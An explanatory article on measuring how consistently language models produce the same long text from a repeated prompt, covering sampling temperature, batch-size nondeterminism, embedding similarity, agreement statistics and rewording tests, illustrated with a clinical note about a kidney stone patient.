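# Intra-Prompt Stability: Testing Language Models by Repeating One Prompt on Long Writing Tasks

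## What does intra-prompt stability measure, and why does one prompt give different texts?

Intra-prompt stability is the degree to which a large language model gives equivalent outputs when someone runs the same prompt on the same input again and again. A large language model is a program, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that continues a piece of text, and the prompt is the text it starts from. Such programs often write something different each time. That matters little for a birthday poem and rather more for a medical record, which is why much of the work on repeated long texts concerns clinical notes. (Rewording the prompt is a separate test, of inter-prompt stability.)

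*Are LLMs reliable?* (Carandang, Araña and colleagues, 2025) uses 112 transcripts of role-played conversations between doctors and patients. In one, a patient named Russell describes a sharp pain below the ribs on his right side that comes and goes and travels towards the groin. Tylenol has not helped. The doctor examines him, explains that a scan shows a half-centimetre kidney stone, prescribes oxycodone every six to eight hours and asks him to come back in one to two weeks. The researchers put each transcript into a prompt with instructions to write an accurate clinical note under headings such as "Medications" and "Results", and sent that identical prompt to each model ten times.

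Each of those ten notes is a run, meaning one complete generation from a fixed model, prompt, input and settings. One note might have "denies vomiting" where another has "no vomiting", a difference that wouldn't matter to a doctor. A third might leave out that Russell's father had kidney stones, and a fourth might put the oxycodone at every four hours. Intra-prompt stability is agreement among such outputs, and much of the difficulty in measuring it is separating harmless differences from ones that matter.

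None of this would be necessary for a multiple-choice question, where an answer key shows which runs are right. Long writing has no such key, and most generation tasks have many good outputs, as Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Text Generation*. The nearest substitute is a reference text, which an expert wrote for the same input and which researchers compare with the model's outputs. It is only one of several acceptable answers, and it may contain errors. For example, the expert's note on Russell records "no masses" in the abdomen, though the doctor in the transcript never mentions masses. A model that correctly left this out would differ from the reference text.

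A study's human gold standard is the expert judgement it treats as most authoritative. This can be a reference text, a checklist of facts, a scoring rubric or direct ratings by clinicians. All of these take experts' time, and Carandang and colleagues relied on automatic scores even though they call human evaluation the gold standard for clinical notes.

Comparing runs with each other doesn't require an expert. Ten notes make 45 pairs, and a tester can check whether the two notes in each pair agree. The idea is older than language models. In content analysis, researchers pay people to label texts and then check whether the same person gives the same text the same label on a second pass. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, apply this check to language models by treating each run as another pass by the same person.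 Their models return short labels, not notes, but the same reasoning applies to longer texts. If one note has oxycodone every four hours and another every six to eight, at least one is wrong, and a tester can know that without having read the transcript.

### Reliability and validity

Agreement between texts is less informative than disagreement, because a model can repeat the same error every time. Measurement theory separates reliability (whether a measurement repeats) from validity (whether it measures the right thing), and intra-prompt stability is a form of reliability. For example, the transcript of Russell's visit gives the size of the stone as ". five centimeter". Suppose a model overlooks the stray point and writes "5 cm" in all ten notes. Its stability on this detail is perfect, but the size is ten times too large. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026), which describes software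 for repeatable output, gives the extreme case of an engine that always returns the same meaningless token and is therefore perfectly deterministic.

Carandang and colleagues tested twelve models on writing clinical notes. Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, typically produced the same note, character for character, in all ten runs. It tied for first on stability, but its notes were the least similar to the experts', scoring 80.5 against 87.3 for the best model. We can't tell from this automatic score how much worse a doctor would find the notes, but the result is good evidence that the two measures track different properties.

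The second property is correctness, which is how well an output matches the source material or the human gold standard. Barrie and colleagues call stability a necessary but not sufficient condition for accuracy. This is true for labels, since a coder who gives two different answers to one item cannot be right both times. For long texts, correctness requires stable content but not identical wording, because ten notes can differ in every sentence and all be correct.

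### One token at a time

Runs differ because the software picks each token, which is a word or a piece of one, at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the software picks one in proportion to those probabilities. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text begins "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software adds its pick to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. If the pick is "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77.

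A setting called temperature controls how far the choice may stray from the favourite. Underneath the probabilities the model has a raw score for every token, and a function called softmax turns scores into probabilities. University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a set of lecture slides, has the version with temperature:

$$P_T(w) = \frac{e^{s(w)/T}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')/T}}$$

Here *s(w)* is the score of token *w*, *T* is the temperature, and the denominator sums over all possible tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the textbook's probabilities for its four words are those at temperature 1. Halving the temperature doubles every score, which has the same effect as squaring each probability and rescaling.

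| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| that | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Two independent runs would pick the same word here 33% of the time at temperature 1 and 45% of the time at 0.5. At 0.1, "all" has about a 95% chance of being picked. At 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token each time.

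Small chances of disagreement add up over a long text. If two runs had a 99% chance of agreeing at each token, they would agree on all 300 tokens of a short note only about 5% of the time. One difference also makes later differences more likely, because each chosen token becomes part of the model's input for the next. For example, the prompt for Russell's note allows both "Chief complaint" and "History of present illness" as the first heading. A run that opens with "Chief complaint" will probably continue with a phrase, while a run that opens with "History of present illness" will probably continue with a paragraph.

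*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect. The model Llama-3.1-8B answered 350 requests one at a time, then answered them again on a server that was handling several at once. Each answer ran to 512 tokens. Usually the two versions matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first mismatch, the next matching stretch was close to zero tokens long for most requests. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the versions were compared position by position, so one extra word can make identical sentences after it count as mismatches.

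Random choice is easy to control. One way is to fix the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its random numbers, because the same seed gives the same draws. Customers of the AI company Cohere can set a seed and get the same text twice, though according to Cohere's *Predictable Outputs*, updates to the model may invalidate the seed. The other way is to set the temperature to 0, which removes the random draws.

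### Why temperature 0 is not enough

In practice, temperature 0 does not make the texts identical. Anthropic warns in *Method*, a page of its documentation for programmers, that results will not be fully deterministic even at 0.0.

The clearest demonstration is in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0, and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words about Feynman's birth on May 11, 1918. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". This first split explains little of the variety, because the 8 runs can account for at most 8 texts. The other 992 must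 have split again later into at least 72.

The cause begins with rounding, because computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a limited number of significant digits. In the lab's three-digit example, 1230 plus 23.4 rounds to 1250. The order of addition can therefore change the result. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 plus 8 rounds to 1240.

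Such a discrepancy can change the text when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example at temperature 0. In one answer, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. When the same question was run on a different set-up, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two texts diverged. The team varied the type of graphics chip, the number of chips and the number of requests in progress. The effect was largest in models that reason at length before answering. On competition mathematics problems, the length of their answers varied by a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The variation almost disappeared when the team stored numbers with more digits. This supports the rounding explanation, although changing the hardware is a harsher test than repeating a prompt on one server.

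Researchers disagree about why one server would add the same numbers in a different order. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the scheduling of parallel threads, because a graphics chip runs many cores at once and the order in which they finish is partly random. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this and has better evidence. It ran the same matrix multiplication on such a chip 1,000 times and got exactly the same result each time.

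To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the lab attributes the different texts to changes in the size of that batch. If the batch is large, each core can do the whole sum for one request. If it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits a long sum among several cores and then adds up the parts. Grouping the same numbers differently changes the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the person sending the prompt can neither see nor control. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* supports this account. Its 2026 experiments gave identical results whenever hardware, software and batch size stayed fixed, apart from some special routines for compressed models. The contents of the neighbouring requests made no difference.

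The lab then tested this explanation by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some parts of the network, and *DiFR* (2025) describes how the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, but fixing the order of the sums was enough to make its texts identical, so this dependence evidently played no role in this test.

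Different texts can still give the same answer. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 of them (about 60%) and the answer on 33 (2.5%). Changes in wording are much harder to separate from changes in substance in a clinical note, because it has no single final answer to extract.

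Making a server produce identical output slows it down, though later versions have reduced the slowdown. In the Thinking Machines test, a standard server took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short texts. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and an improved version took 42. Later that month LMSYS, the organisation behind the server software SGLang, reported in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* that its own version had an average slowdown of 34.35%, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version. Most of the slowdowns LMSYS measured for its version were between 25% and 45%. In one of its checks, 50 trials gave 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode.

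Gond and colleagues found a worse case in SGLang, where the whole batch had to use the slow kernels when one request out of eleven needed repeatable output, and the server's throughput fell by 56%. By November 2026 Xin and colleagues could serve repeatable text at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, while the deterministic modes built into SGLang and its rival vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times. The Chinese lab DeepSeek has built batch-invariant kernels into its own system and describes the overhead as minimal in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Speed is therefore a weaker reason not to offer repeatable text than it was in 2025. But SGLang's current documentation, *Deterministic Inference*, still lists the deterministic mode as off by default, and someone who tests a model over the internet usually can't change the server's settings.

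Switching on deterministic mode may not be enough either. Qin and colleagues compared the raw scores that SGLang and vLLM computed for the same text in their deterministic modes. Most configurations matched perfectly on Llama 3.1-8B, but every configuration produced mismatches on Google's Gemma3-4B. Batch size is only one source of rounding differences. Rounding can also change when a server splits a long prompt into pieces or reuses stored computation for a prompt it has already seen. Reuse matters particularly for a stability test, because the server may process the repeated prompt from scratch on the first run and reuse that computation on later ones. A mismatch in the scores changes the text only where two tokens have close scores.

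### Comparing meanings with numbers

The difference between the Feynman texts was harmless, because Queens is part of New York City and both versions are true. A program that compares texts character by character still counts them as different. It would also count "denies vomiting" and "no vomiting" as different. Researchers use embeddings to score closeness in meaning. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a token. A trained network assigns the numbers so that embeddings with similar meanings are close together.

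Two numbers are enough to show the principle. Let the first stand for how much a note is about pain and the second for how much it is about kidneys. Note A gets (3, 4), and each note becomes an arrow from the origin to its point. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To compute it, multiply the matching numbers, add the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

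$$\cos(A, B) = \frac{a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2}{|A|\,|B|}$$

Note B, at (4, 3), has a slightly different emphasis from A. The products add up to 24 and both arrows have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Note C, at (6, 8), has the same mix as A at twice the strength, so it points in the same direction and its cosine with A is exactly 1. A note only about pain, at (5, 0), and one only about kidneys, at (0, 5), are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The sum of products alone is biased by the length of the arrows, as Singh (2024) notes in *Natural Language Processing*, so the cosine divides that sum by the product of the two lengths.

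Real embeddings have at least hundreds of numbers, and no single number has a label like "pain". Researchers take the mean or median of these similarities over all pairs of runs to estimate semantic consistency, the similarity in meaning among repeated outputs. The accuracy of the estimate depends on what the numbers capture. In the two-number example, a note with oxycodone every four hours and a note with oxycodone every six to eight hours have the same numbers for pain and kidneys, so their cosine is 1.

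## How does repeating a prompt differ from rewording it?

Ten matching notes show that a model handles one prompt consistently, but not what would happen if another clinic asked for the same note in slightly different words. To find out, researchers test for inter-prompt stability, which means that the outputs still agree when the prompt is reworded but the request stays the same.

### Runs and wordings as coders

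Researchers who use human coders check whether one coder gives the same labels on two passes (intra-coder reliability) and whether different coders give the same labels (inter-coder reliability). Barrie and colleagues based their Prompt Stability Score on these two checks in 2024 and revised it in May 2026. Repeated runs correspond to one coder's passes, and reworded prompts correspond to different coders. The analogy is looser for rewording, because two people bring different knowledge to a text, while two wordings go to the same model. Agreement between wordings is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between people.

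The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of agreement when one label is much more common than the others. If a model labels nearly every tweet "not populist", two runs will usually match even if the model picks the few exceptions at random. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard statistic in content analysis, corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D<sub>o</sub>* is the observed disagreement, which for simple labels is the share of label pairs on the same item that differ. *D<sub>e</sub>* is the disagreement expected after randomly shuffling all the labels among the items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

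Suppose two runs label 100 tweets and differ on 10 of them. If half of the labels are "populist", shuffled labels would differ about 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80. If only a tenth of the labels are "populist", shuffled labels would differ about 18% of the time, and alpha drops to 0.45 even though the runs still differ on 10 tweets. For labels on a numerical scale, Barrie and colleagues use squared differences, so a disagreement between 3 and 7 counts sixteen times as much as one between 3 and 4.

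They tested the score on twelve labelling tasks, including identifying US senators' party from their tweets, the tone of newspaper articles and the ideology of British party manifestos. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, labelled up to 500 items per task at a temperature of 0.1. To measure intra-prompt stability, they ran the same prompt 30 times. After each run, they recalculated alpha over all the runs so far to see how quickly the estimate settled. They also calculated it for each pair of consecutive runs to see how much the labels changed from one run to the next.

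To measure inter-prompt stability, the team had a separate paraphrasing model, PEGASUS, reword everything in each prompt except the instruction about the answer format. PEGASUS has its own temperature setting, and the team generated ten rewordings at each of 25 temperatures from 0.1 to 5.0. At low temperatures, it makes small changes that a researcher might have made. At high temperatures, the meaning can drift, so the team treats those results as a stress test. Automatic rewording makes it harder for researchers to choose only the wordings that give good results.

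Most tasks were stable when the prompt stayed the same. The least stable was predicting whether someone voted for Biden or Trump from a profile that left out party and ideology. Rewording the prompt reduced stability more. On seven of the twelve tasks, alpha quickly fell below 0.8 or fluctuated substantially, even at fairly low paraphraser temperatures. The 0.8 threshold comes from research on human coders, where people often take it as a sign of strong agreement. Barrie and colleagues use it as a guide rather than a pass mark. GPT-4o-mini, a newer model, did better on most of the worst tasks but not on predicting votes.

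A low score under rewording can come from answers that ignore the requested format. One task was to sort survey answers about the most important issue facing Britain. Alpha was high across repeated runs but varied a lot across wordings. Removing the answers that ignored the format improved agreement sharply. The same filter hardly changed the results for voters, which suggests that the profiles contain too little information.

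### Why alpha does not suit long texts

Alpha works for labels because the same few labels recur, but clinical notes rarely repeat word for word. Suppose a model writes ten notes for each of 112 patients and no two are identical. If each note counts as its own category, every pair of notes differs, whether they describe the same patient or different ones. Observed and expected disagreement are then both 1, so alpha is 0, even if all ten notes on a patient have the same content.

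Alpha can also take graded distances, so a researcher could use 1 minus the cosine similarity between two notes' embeddings. But the expected disagreement would then depend on the mix of patients. Suppose notes on the same patient are 0.05 apart on average. In a general practice, where notes picked at random might be 0.25 apart, alpha would be 0.80. In a clinic that treats only kidney stones, random notes might be 0.10 apart, and alpha would fall to 0.50 even though the model was just as stable. A guide value of 0.8 is therefore of little use for notes. A single distance between two notes would also miss a changed dose of oxycodone.

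### Repeatability and reproducibility

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls these properties repeatability and reproducibility in its non-binding draft guidance on medical software with AI. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applies the FDA's definitions to language models. Repeatability is "the closeness of agreement of repeated measurements taken under the same conditions". Reproducibility is the same closeness under different conditions that the testers specify in advance.

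Repeatability corresponds to intra-prompt stability. Reproducibility is broader than inter-prompt stability, because it also covers changes of user or equipment. Shyr and colleagues varied the reasoning method in their prompts, not just the wording. Their five prompts ask for a diagnosis by different methods, such as step-by-step deduction, the underlying physiology or Bayesian inference (starting from a prior probability and updating it on the evidence). They tested ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B on 518 questions from the US medical licensing exam and the cases of 90 real patients with rare diseases. They ran each prompt 100 times per case on each model at temperature 0.5, which produced 912,000 texts.

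They turned each text into an embedding. For one prompt with *R* runs, the repeatability score takes the average cosine over all pairs of runs and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$S_{\text{repeat}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{R(R-1)}\sum_{r<s}\cos(e_r, e_s)\right)$$

Here *e<sub>r</sub>* is the embedding of run *r*. The reproducibility score starts with the average embedding of all 100 runs for each prompt, written *ē<sup>(p)</sup>*, and compares these averages across the *P* prompts:

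$$S_{\text{reprod}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{2}{P(P-1)}\sum_{p<q}\cos(\bar{e}^{(p)}, \bar{e}^{(q)})\right)$$

The rescaling makes the scores look high and halves the differences between them. A cosine of 0.80 becomes 0.90, and a cosine of 0, like the one between the pain-only and kidney-only notes in the two-number example, becomes 0.50. These scores are comparable with plain cosines from another study only after the rescaling is undone.

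Averaging the runs is a bigger problem because it removes most of the run-to-run noise from the reproducibility score, while the repeatability score keeps all of it. Suppose a prompt produces a note only about pain, at (5, 0), in half of its 100 runs and a note only about kidneys, at (0, 5), in the other half. The average cosine between runs is about 0.49, so repeatability is about 0.75. If a second prompt behaves the same way, both prompts have an average embedding of (2.5, 2.5), so the cosine between the averages is 1 and reproducibility is 1.00. These scores don't show that changing the prompt alters the text less than repeating it does. A fair test would compare single runs of one prompt with single runs of the other.

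Shyr and colleagues also calculate "internal" versions of both scores from the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 4.9 when 30 tokens are equally likely. Internal repeatability is 1 minus the average entropy divided by 4.9. The four candidate words after "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of about 1.75, so a text with that much uncertainty at every token would score 0.64. This score can be calculated from a single run, so it reflects how much the texts could vary rather than how much they did. Internal reproducibility compares only the amount of entropy under each prompt, so two prompts could lead to opposite diagnoses and still get a perfect score if their texts were equally random.

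Llama 3.2-1B, the very small model that tied for first on stability in the test with clinical notes, had the highest semantic reproducibility of the three models. Shyr and colleagues suggest that its limited capacity keeps it from overfitting to particular prompts. Another possible explanation is that it ignores many of the instructions in the prompt. A model that follows instructions should write differently when one prompt calls for Bayesian inference and another for physiology, so a lower score on this test isn't clearly a fault.

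The repeatability results are easier to interpret. ChatGPT-4's texts were more alike across runs under the Bayesian prompt than under the others. Intra-prompt stability is therefore partly a property of the prompt, and a result for one prompt may not hold for the next. (Neither kind of score had much connection with whether the diagnosis was right.)

### One run per wording

Many tests of rewording, including the one by Barrie and colleagues, run each wording only once. But two runs of the same wording also differ, so some of the variation between wordings would have appeared without any rewording.

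The size of the problem is easy to calculate if researchers give each note a numerical grade and measure the spread of grades by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Let *V*<sub>prompt</sub> be the variance that comes from the wording and *V*<sub>run</sub> the variance among repeated runs of one wording. If the researchers average *n* runs for each wording, the variance they observe between wordings is on average:

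$$V_{\text{observed}} = V_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{n}$$

Suppose differences in wording contribute a variance of 1, and differences between runs of the same wording contribute a variance of 4. With one run per wording, researchers observe a variance of 5 between wordings, so four fifths of the apparent effect of wording is noise. Averaging ten runs per wording reduces the observed variance to 1.4, of which 0.4 is noise. Researchers can also estimate the noise from the spread among runs of the same wording and subtract it.

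This spread can't be measured from a single run. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on benchmark design, gives this as a reason for running everything three times. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how changes to a prompt affect a model's answers, has only one run per item and version, so it treats its estimate of the prompt's effect as an upper bound. Any such estimate from single runs should be read the same way.

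Spreading runs over many wordings is still the better choice for someone who only wants a model's typical grade. Averaging over runs of one wording reduces only the noise from runs, while averaging over wordings also reduces the variation from wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) sets out this logic for test items, prompts and repetitions. With the variances above, the average grade from ten runs of one wording has a variance of 1.4, while the average from one run of each of ten wordings has a variance of 0.5. Finding out why the grades vary still requires repeating each wording.

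*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. Each judge got the same item four times, twice with one wording and twice with another. For example, one wording was "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other was "Is the following statement accurate?" The measure is the agreement between different wordings minus the agreement between identical prompts.

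Even this correction can mislead. One task was to rate the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, and two of the judges had very different results:

| Judge | Same rating, identical prompt | Same rating, reworded prompt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 67% | 33 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

DeepSeek's ratings changed on a third of the repeats, so it had much less agreement to lose when the prompt was reworded, and after rewording it was less consistent than Llama. Its small loss therefore doesn't show that wording hardly affects it. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret a result when agreement on identical prompts is below 90%. Among the results that met this standard, rewording reduced agreement on coherence by 18 points on average. On the other three tasks, which gave the judge only two possible answers, it reduced agreement by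 3 to 6 points.

The same reasoning applies to the Prompt Stability Score. Most of its tasks were nearly stable across 30 runs, so variation between runs can explain little of their decline under rewording. The voter profiles were unstable even before rewording, so it is unknown how much of their low score comes from the wording.

### Which effect is larger?

The answer depends on what the researchers measure. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked twelve models for things to do with a plastic bottle. They used ten prompts and ran each one 100 times on each model. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the team also counted the ideas, which psychologists call fluency. They then divided the variance among its sources:

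| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Repeated runs, same model and prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |

The interaction arises because some prompts help some models more than others. Its share for fluency is what remains after subtracting the three reported shares. Someone who has already chosen a model can leave out the first row. The prompt and the interaction then together account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality but only 31% in fluency, and repeated runs account for the rest.

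The prompt's large effect on originality comes mostly from differences in strategy rather than wording. Five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as telling the model that it is the most creative person on the planet. Four made minor changes to the basic prompt, such as synonyms or spelling errors, and scored about the same as it did on originality. One minor change, a ban on titles and colons, did reduce fluency, the number of ideas. None of the prompts asked for many ideas or few, which may be why the prompt had so little effect on fluency overall.

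Repeating a prompt also affected the answers more than changing the prompt did in a study of disaster medicine. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* (Franc, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 in September 2023 on START, a protocol that sorts casualties into red, yellow, green and black by how urgently they need care. Five doctors working independently wrote nine prompts. The team ran each prompt ten times on each of 391 simulated patients, which produced 35,190 answers.

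They analysed the answers with a method used in factories, where several workers measure the same parts with the same gauge. In this study, the patients are the parts, the prompts are the workers and the model is the gauge. Repeating the same prompt accounted for 14% of the variation and changing the prompt for about 4% (4.1% in the abstract, 4.2% in the results). Nearly all the rest came from differences between patients. All ten runs gave the same colour for only 49% of the combinations.

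The choice of prompt still affected accuracy, which was 47% with the worst prompt and about 72% with the best. Some prompts also gave more repeatable answers than others. With the colours numbered from 1 to 4, the gap between the highest and lowest of ten runs averaged 0.36 for the steadiest prompt and 1.27 for the least steady. The answers were single words from a model that is now more than three years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a current model writes a clinical note.

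A more recent experiment seems to contradict the triage result. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, had four models answer about 400 questions in seven equivalent wordings, five times per wording. They compared each model's answers on three sets of questions. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, two answers were more likely to differ in correctness when the wording changed than when it was repeated. Qwen-3 8B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, differed in correctness 17.2% of the time across wordings and 6.6% across repeats.

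But the two studies compare different quantities. Two answers to different wordings also come from different runs, so the 17.2% includes run noise. Franc and colleagues separated the two sources before comparing them. In the earlier example, where wording has a variance of 1 and runs have a variance of 4, grades would vary more across wordings than across repeats (5 against 4), even though runs contribute four times as much as wording. For Qwen, rewording added 10.6 points to a base of 6.6, so wording was the larger source.

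Faghih and colleagues also compared five attempts at a question using one wording with five attempts using different wordings. Varying the wording raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points, but lowered the chance that all five were right by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A test that only repeats one prompt will therefore tend to overstate how dependable a model is for people who word the same question differently.

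### Keeping the request the same

A rewording test makes sense only if all the wordings are requests for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error* requires them to share the same task, inserted material, answer format and scoring. Keeping the meaning the same is harder. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) points out that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can have very similar embeddings. A check based on embeddings might therefore accept the second as a rewording of the first.

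Their own check was much stricter. GPT-4o-mini wrote ten rewordings of each of 200 medical exam questions, with instructions to keep every clinical fact unchanged. Three models trained to recognise whether one text implies another then compared each rewording with the original. A rewording passed if at least two of the three models classified each version as implying the other. Language models and a clinician reviewed the 1,776 that passed, leaving 1,761 of the original 2,000. Without the check, up to 12% of the rewordings might have changed the question's meaning, and a sensible change in the answer would have counted as instability.

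Alkaeed and colleagues also avoided run-to-run variation by taking the answer option with the highest probability instead of generating text. Any change in the answer must then come from the wording. This method works well for multiple-choice questions, but it can't measure run-to-run variation, and it has no equivalent for a long note.

### What each test can detect

Repeating a prompt can't show whether the output depends on small choices of wording. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, asked three models to pick the top 20 genes from a table of statistics, using two similar prompts. Each prompt gave highly stable lists over ten runs. Riasat then measured the overlap between the two prompts' lists by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on either. The result was 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.74 for GPT-5.2 and 0.08 for Gemini 3, whose lists had only about three genes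 in common. Some difference was reasonable, because one prompt put slightly more emphasis on statistical significance and the other on the size of the effect. But a researcher who only repeated one of the prompts on Gemini 3 would have seen a stable list, with no sign that the other prompt would replace most of it.

The same could happen with Russell's note. Suppose the heading "Medications" leads a model to list both the oxycodone and the Tylenol that didn't help, while "Current medications" leads it to list only the oxycodone. Ten runs with the same heading would all give the same list, so only rewording the heading would expose the difference. The clinic could then decide which list it wants and specify it in the prompt.

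Rewording a prompt can't identify variation that occurs when the prompt stays the same. Suppose the model wrongly lists the oxycodone as every four hours in two notes out of ten, whatever the wording. A tester who tries ten wordings once each will probably find a wrong dose or two, blame the wordings that produced them and switch to one that got the dose right. The error will still appear in about a fifth of the notes. The tester would probably have caught it by running the chosen prompt ten times.

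## How is the similarity of whole texts scored?

The simplest way to compare ten notes is to check whether they are identical, character for character. This needs no encoder or expert, and two testers will always get the same result. But the two common ways of turning the check into a score can give very different numbers for the same ten notes.

### Counting identical texts

Carandang and colleagues use the consistency rate, the share of all pairs of runs whose texts match exactly. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) uses the total agreement rate, the share of test items on which all *N* runs match. For a single item, total agreement is either 1 or 0.

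Suppose nine notes on Russell are identical and the tenth has an extra comma. The nine make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 matching pairs out of 45, so the consistency rate is 80%. If five runs gave one text and five gave another, 20 of the 45 pairs would match, and the consistency rate would be 44%. Total agreement is 0 in both cases.

Total agreement also depends on the number of runs. If a model writes its usual text in 95% of runs and a new text in each of the others, about 90% of pairs of runs will match (0.95 × 0.95), however many runs there are. But all runs will match on 77% of items with five runs, 60% with ten and 21% with thirty. Atil and colleagues therefore put the number of runs in the metric's name, as in TAR@10, and two results are comparable only if that number is the same.

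Their experiment covered five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, and eight multiple-choice tasks. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The team calculated total agreement on the raw text and again on the chosen option, which a program extracted from the text. "The answer is a)" and "a) is the answer" count as different texts but the same answer. These are GPT-4o's results on five of the tasks, with a few solved examples in the prompt:

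| Task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% |
| Spotting a humorous edit of a film or band name | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| European history | 81.2% | 9.1% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o never produced identical text in all ten runs on either the humorous edits or the mathematics. Its answers almost always stayed the same on the humorous edits but changed on half of the mathematics questions. The raw-text score doesn't show this difference. Unstable answers also affected accuracy. Another model, Mixtral-8x7B, got 75% of the mathematics questions right in at least one run but only 3% right in all ten.

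The extraction program is a weak point of the method. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 reportedly gave the same text on 97.2% of the humorous edits but the same answer on only 95.6%. These figures can't both be right, because identical texts contain identical answers. Atil and colleagues warn that much of the program is hard-coded, so it may have caused the error.

Longer outputs agreed less, both in their text and in their answers. Small chances of disagreement that add up from token to token would explain the result for text. The result for answers is harder to interpret because difficult questions may lead to both longer workings and less certain answers. Atil and colleagues suggest that companies could make outputs more stable by limiting their length. The correlation doesn't show that this would work, and a length limit on a clinical note could cut off the treatment plan.

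Long texts such as notes have no single answer to extract, so only the strict version of the test, which requires an exact match, applies to them. A perfect score is still useful because ten identical notes need no further comparison. A lower score is hard to interpret, because if nine notes on Russell are identical, the consistency rate is 80% whether the tenth has an extra comma or describes a different patient.

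### Counting words

Length is almost as easy to check. If four notes have 240, 250, 260 and 250 words and the fifth has 120, the fifth has probably left something out. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, measure this with the standard deviation of the lengths and with that standard deviation divided by the mean length:

$$\text{LSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(L_i - \mu)^2} \qquad \text{LVC} = \frac{\text{LSD}}{\mu}$$

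Here *L<sub>i</sub>* is the length of run *i* and *μ* is the mean over *N* runs. For the five notes, the mean is 224 words, the standard deviation is 52 and the variation coefficient (LVC) is 23%. If the last note had 250 words, close to the others, the coefficient would be 2.5%. With five runs, the number He and colleagues used, dividing by *N* instead of the usual *N* − 1 makes the spread look about 11% smaller.

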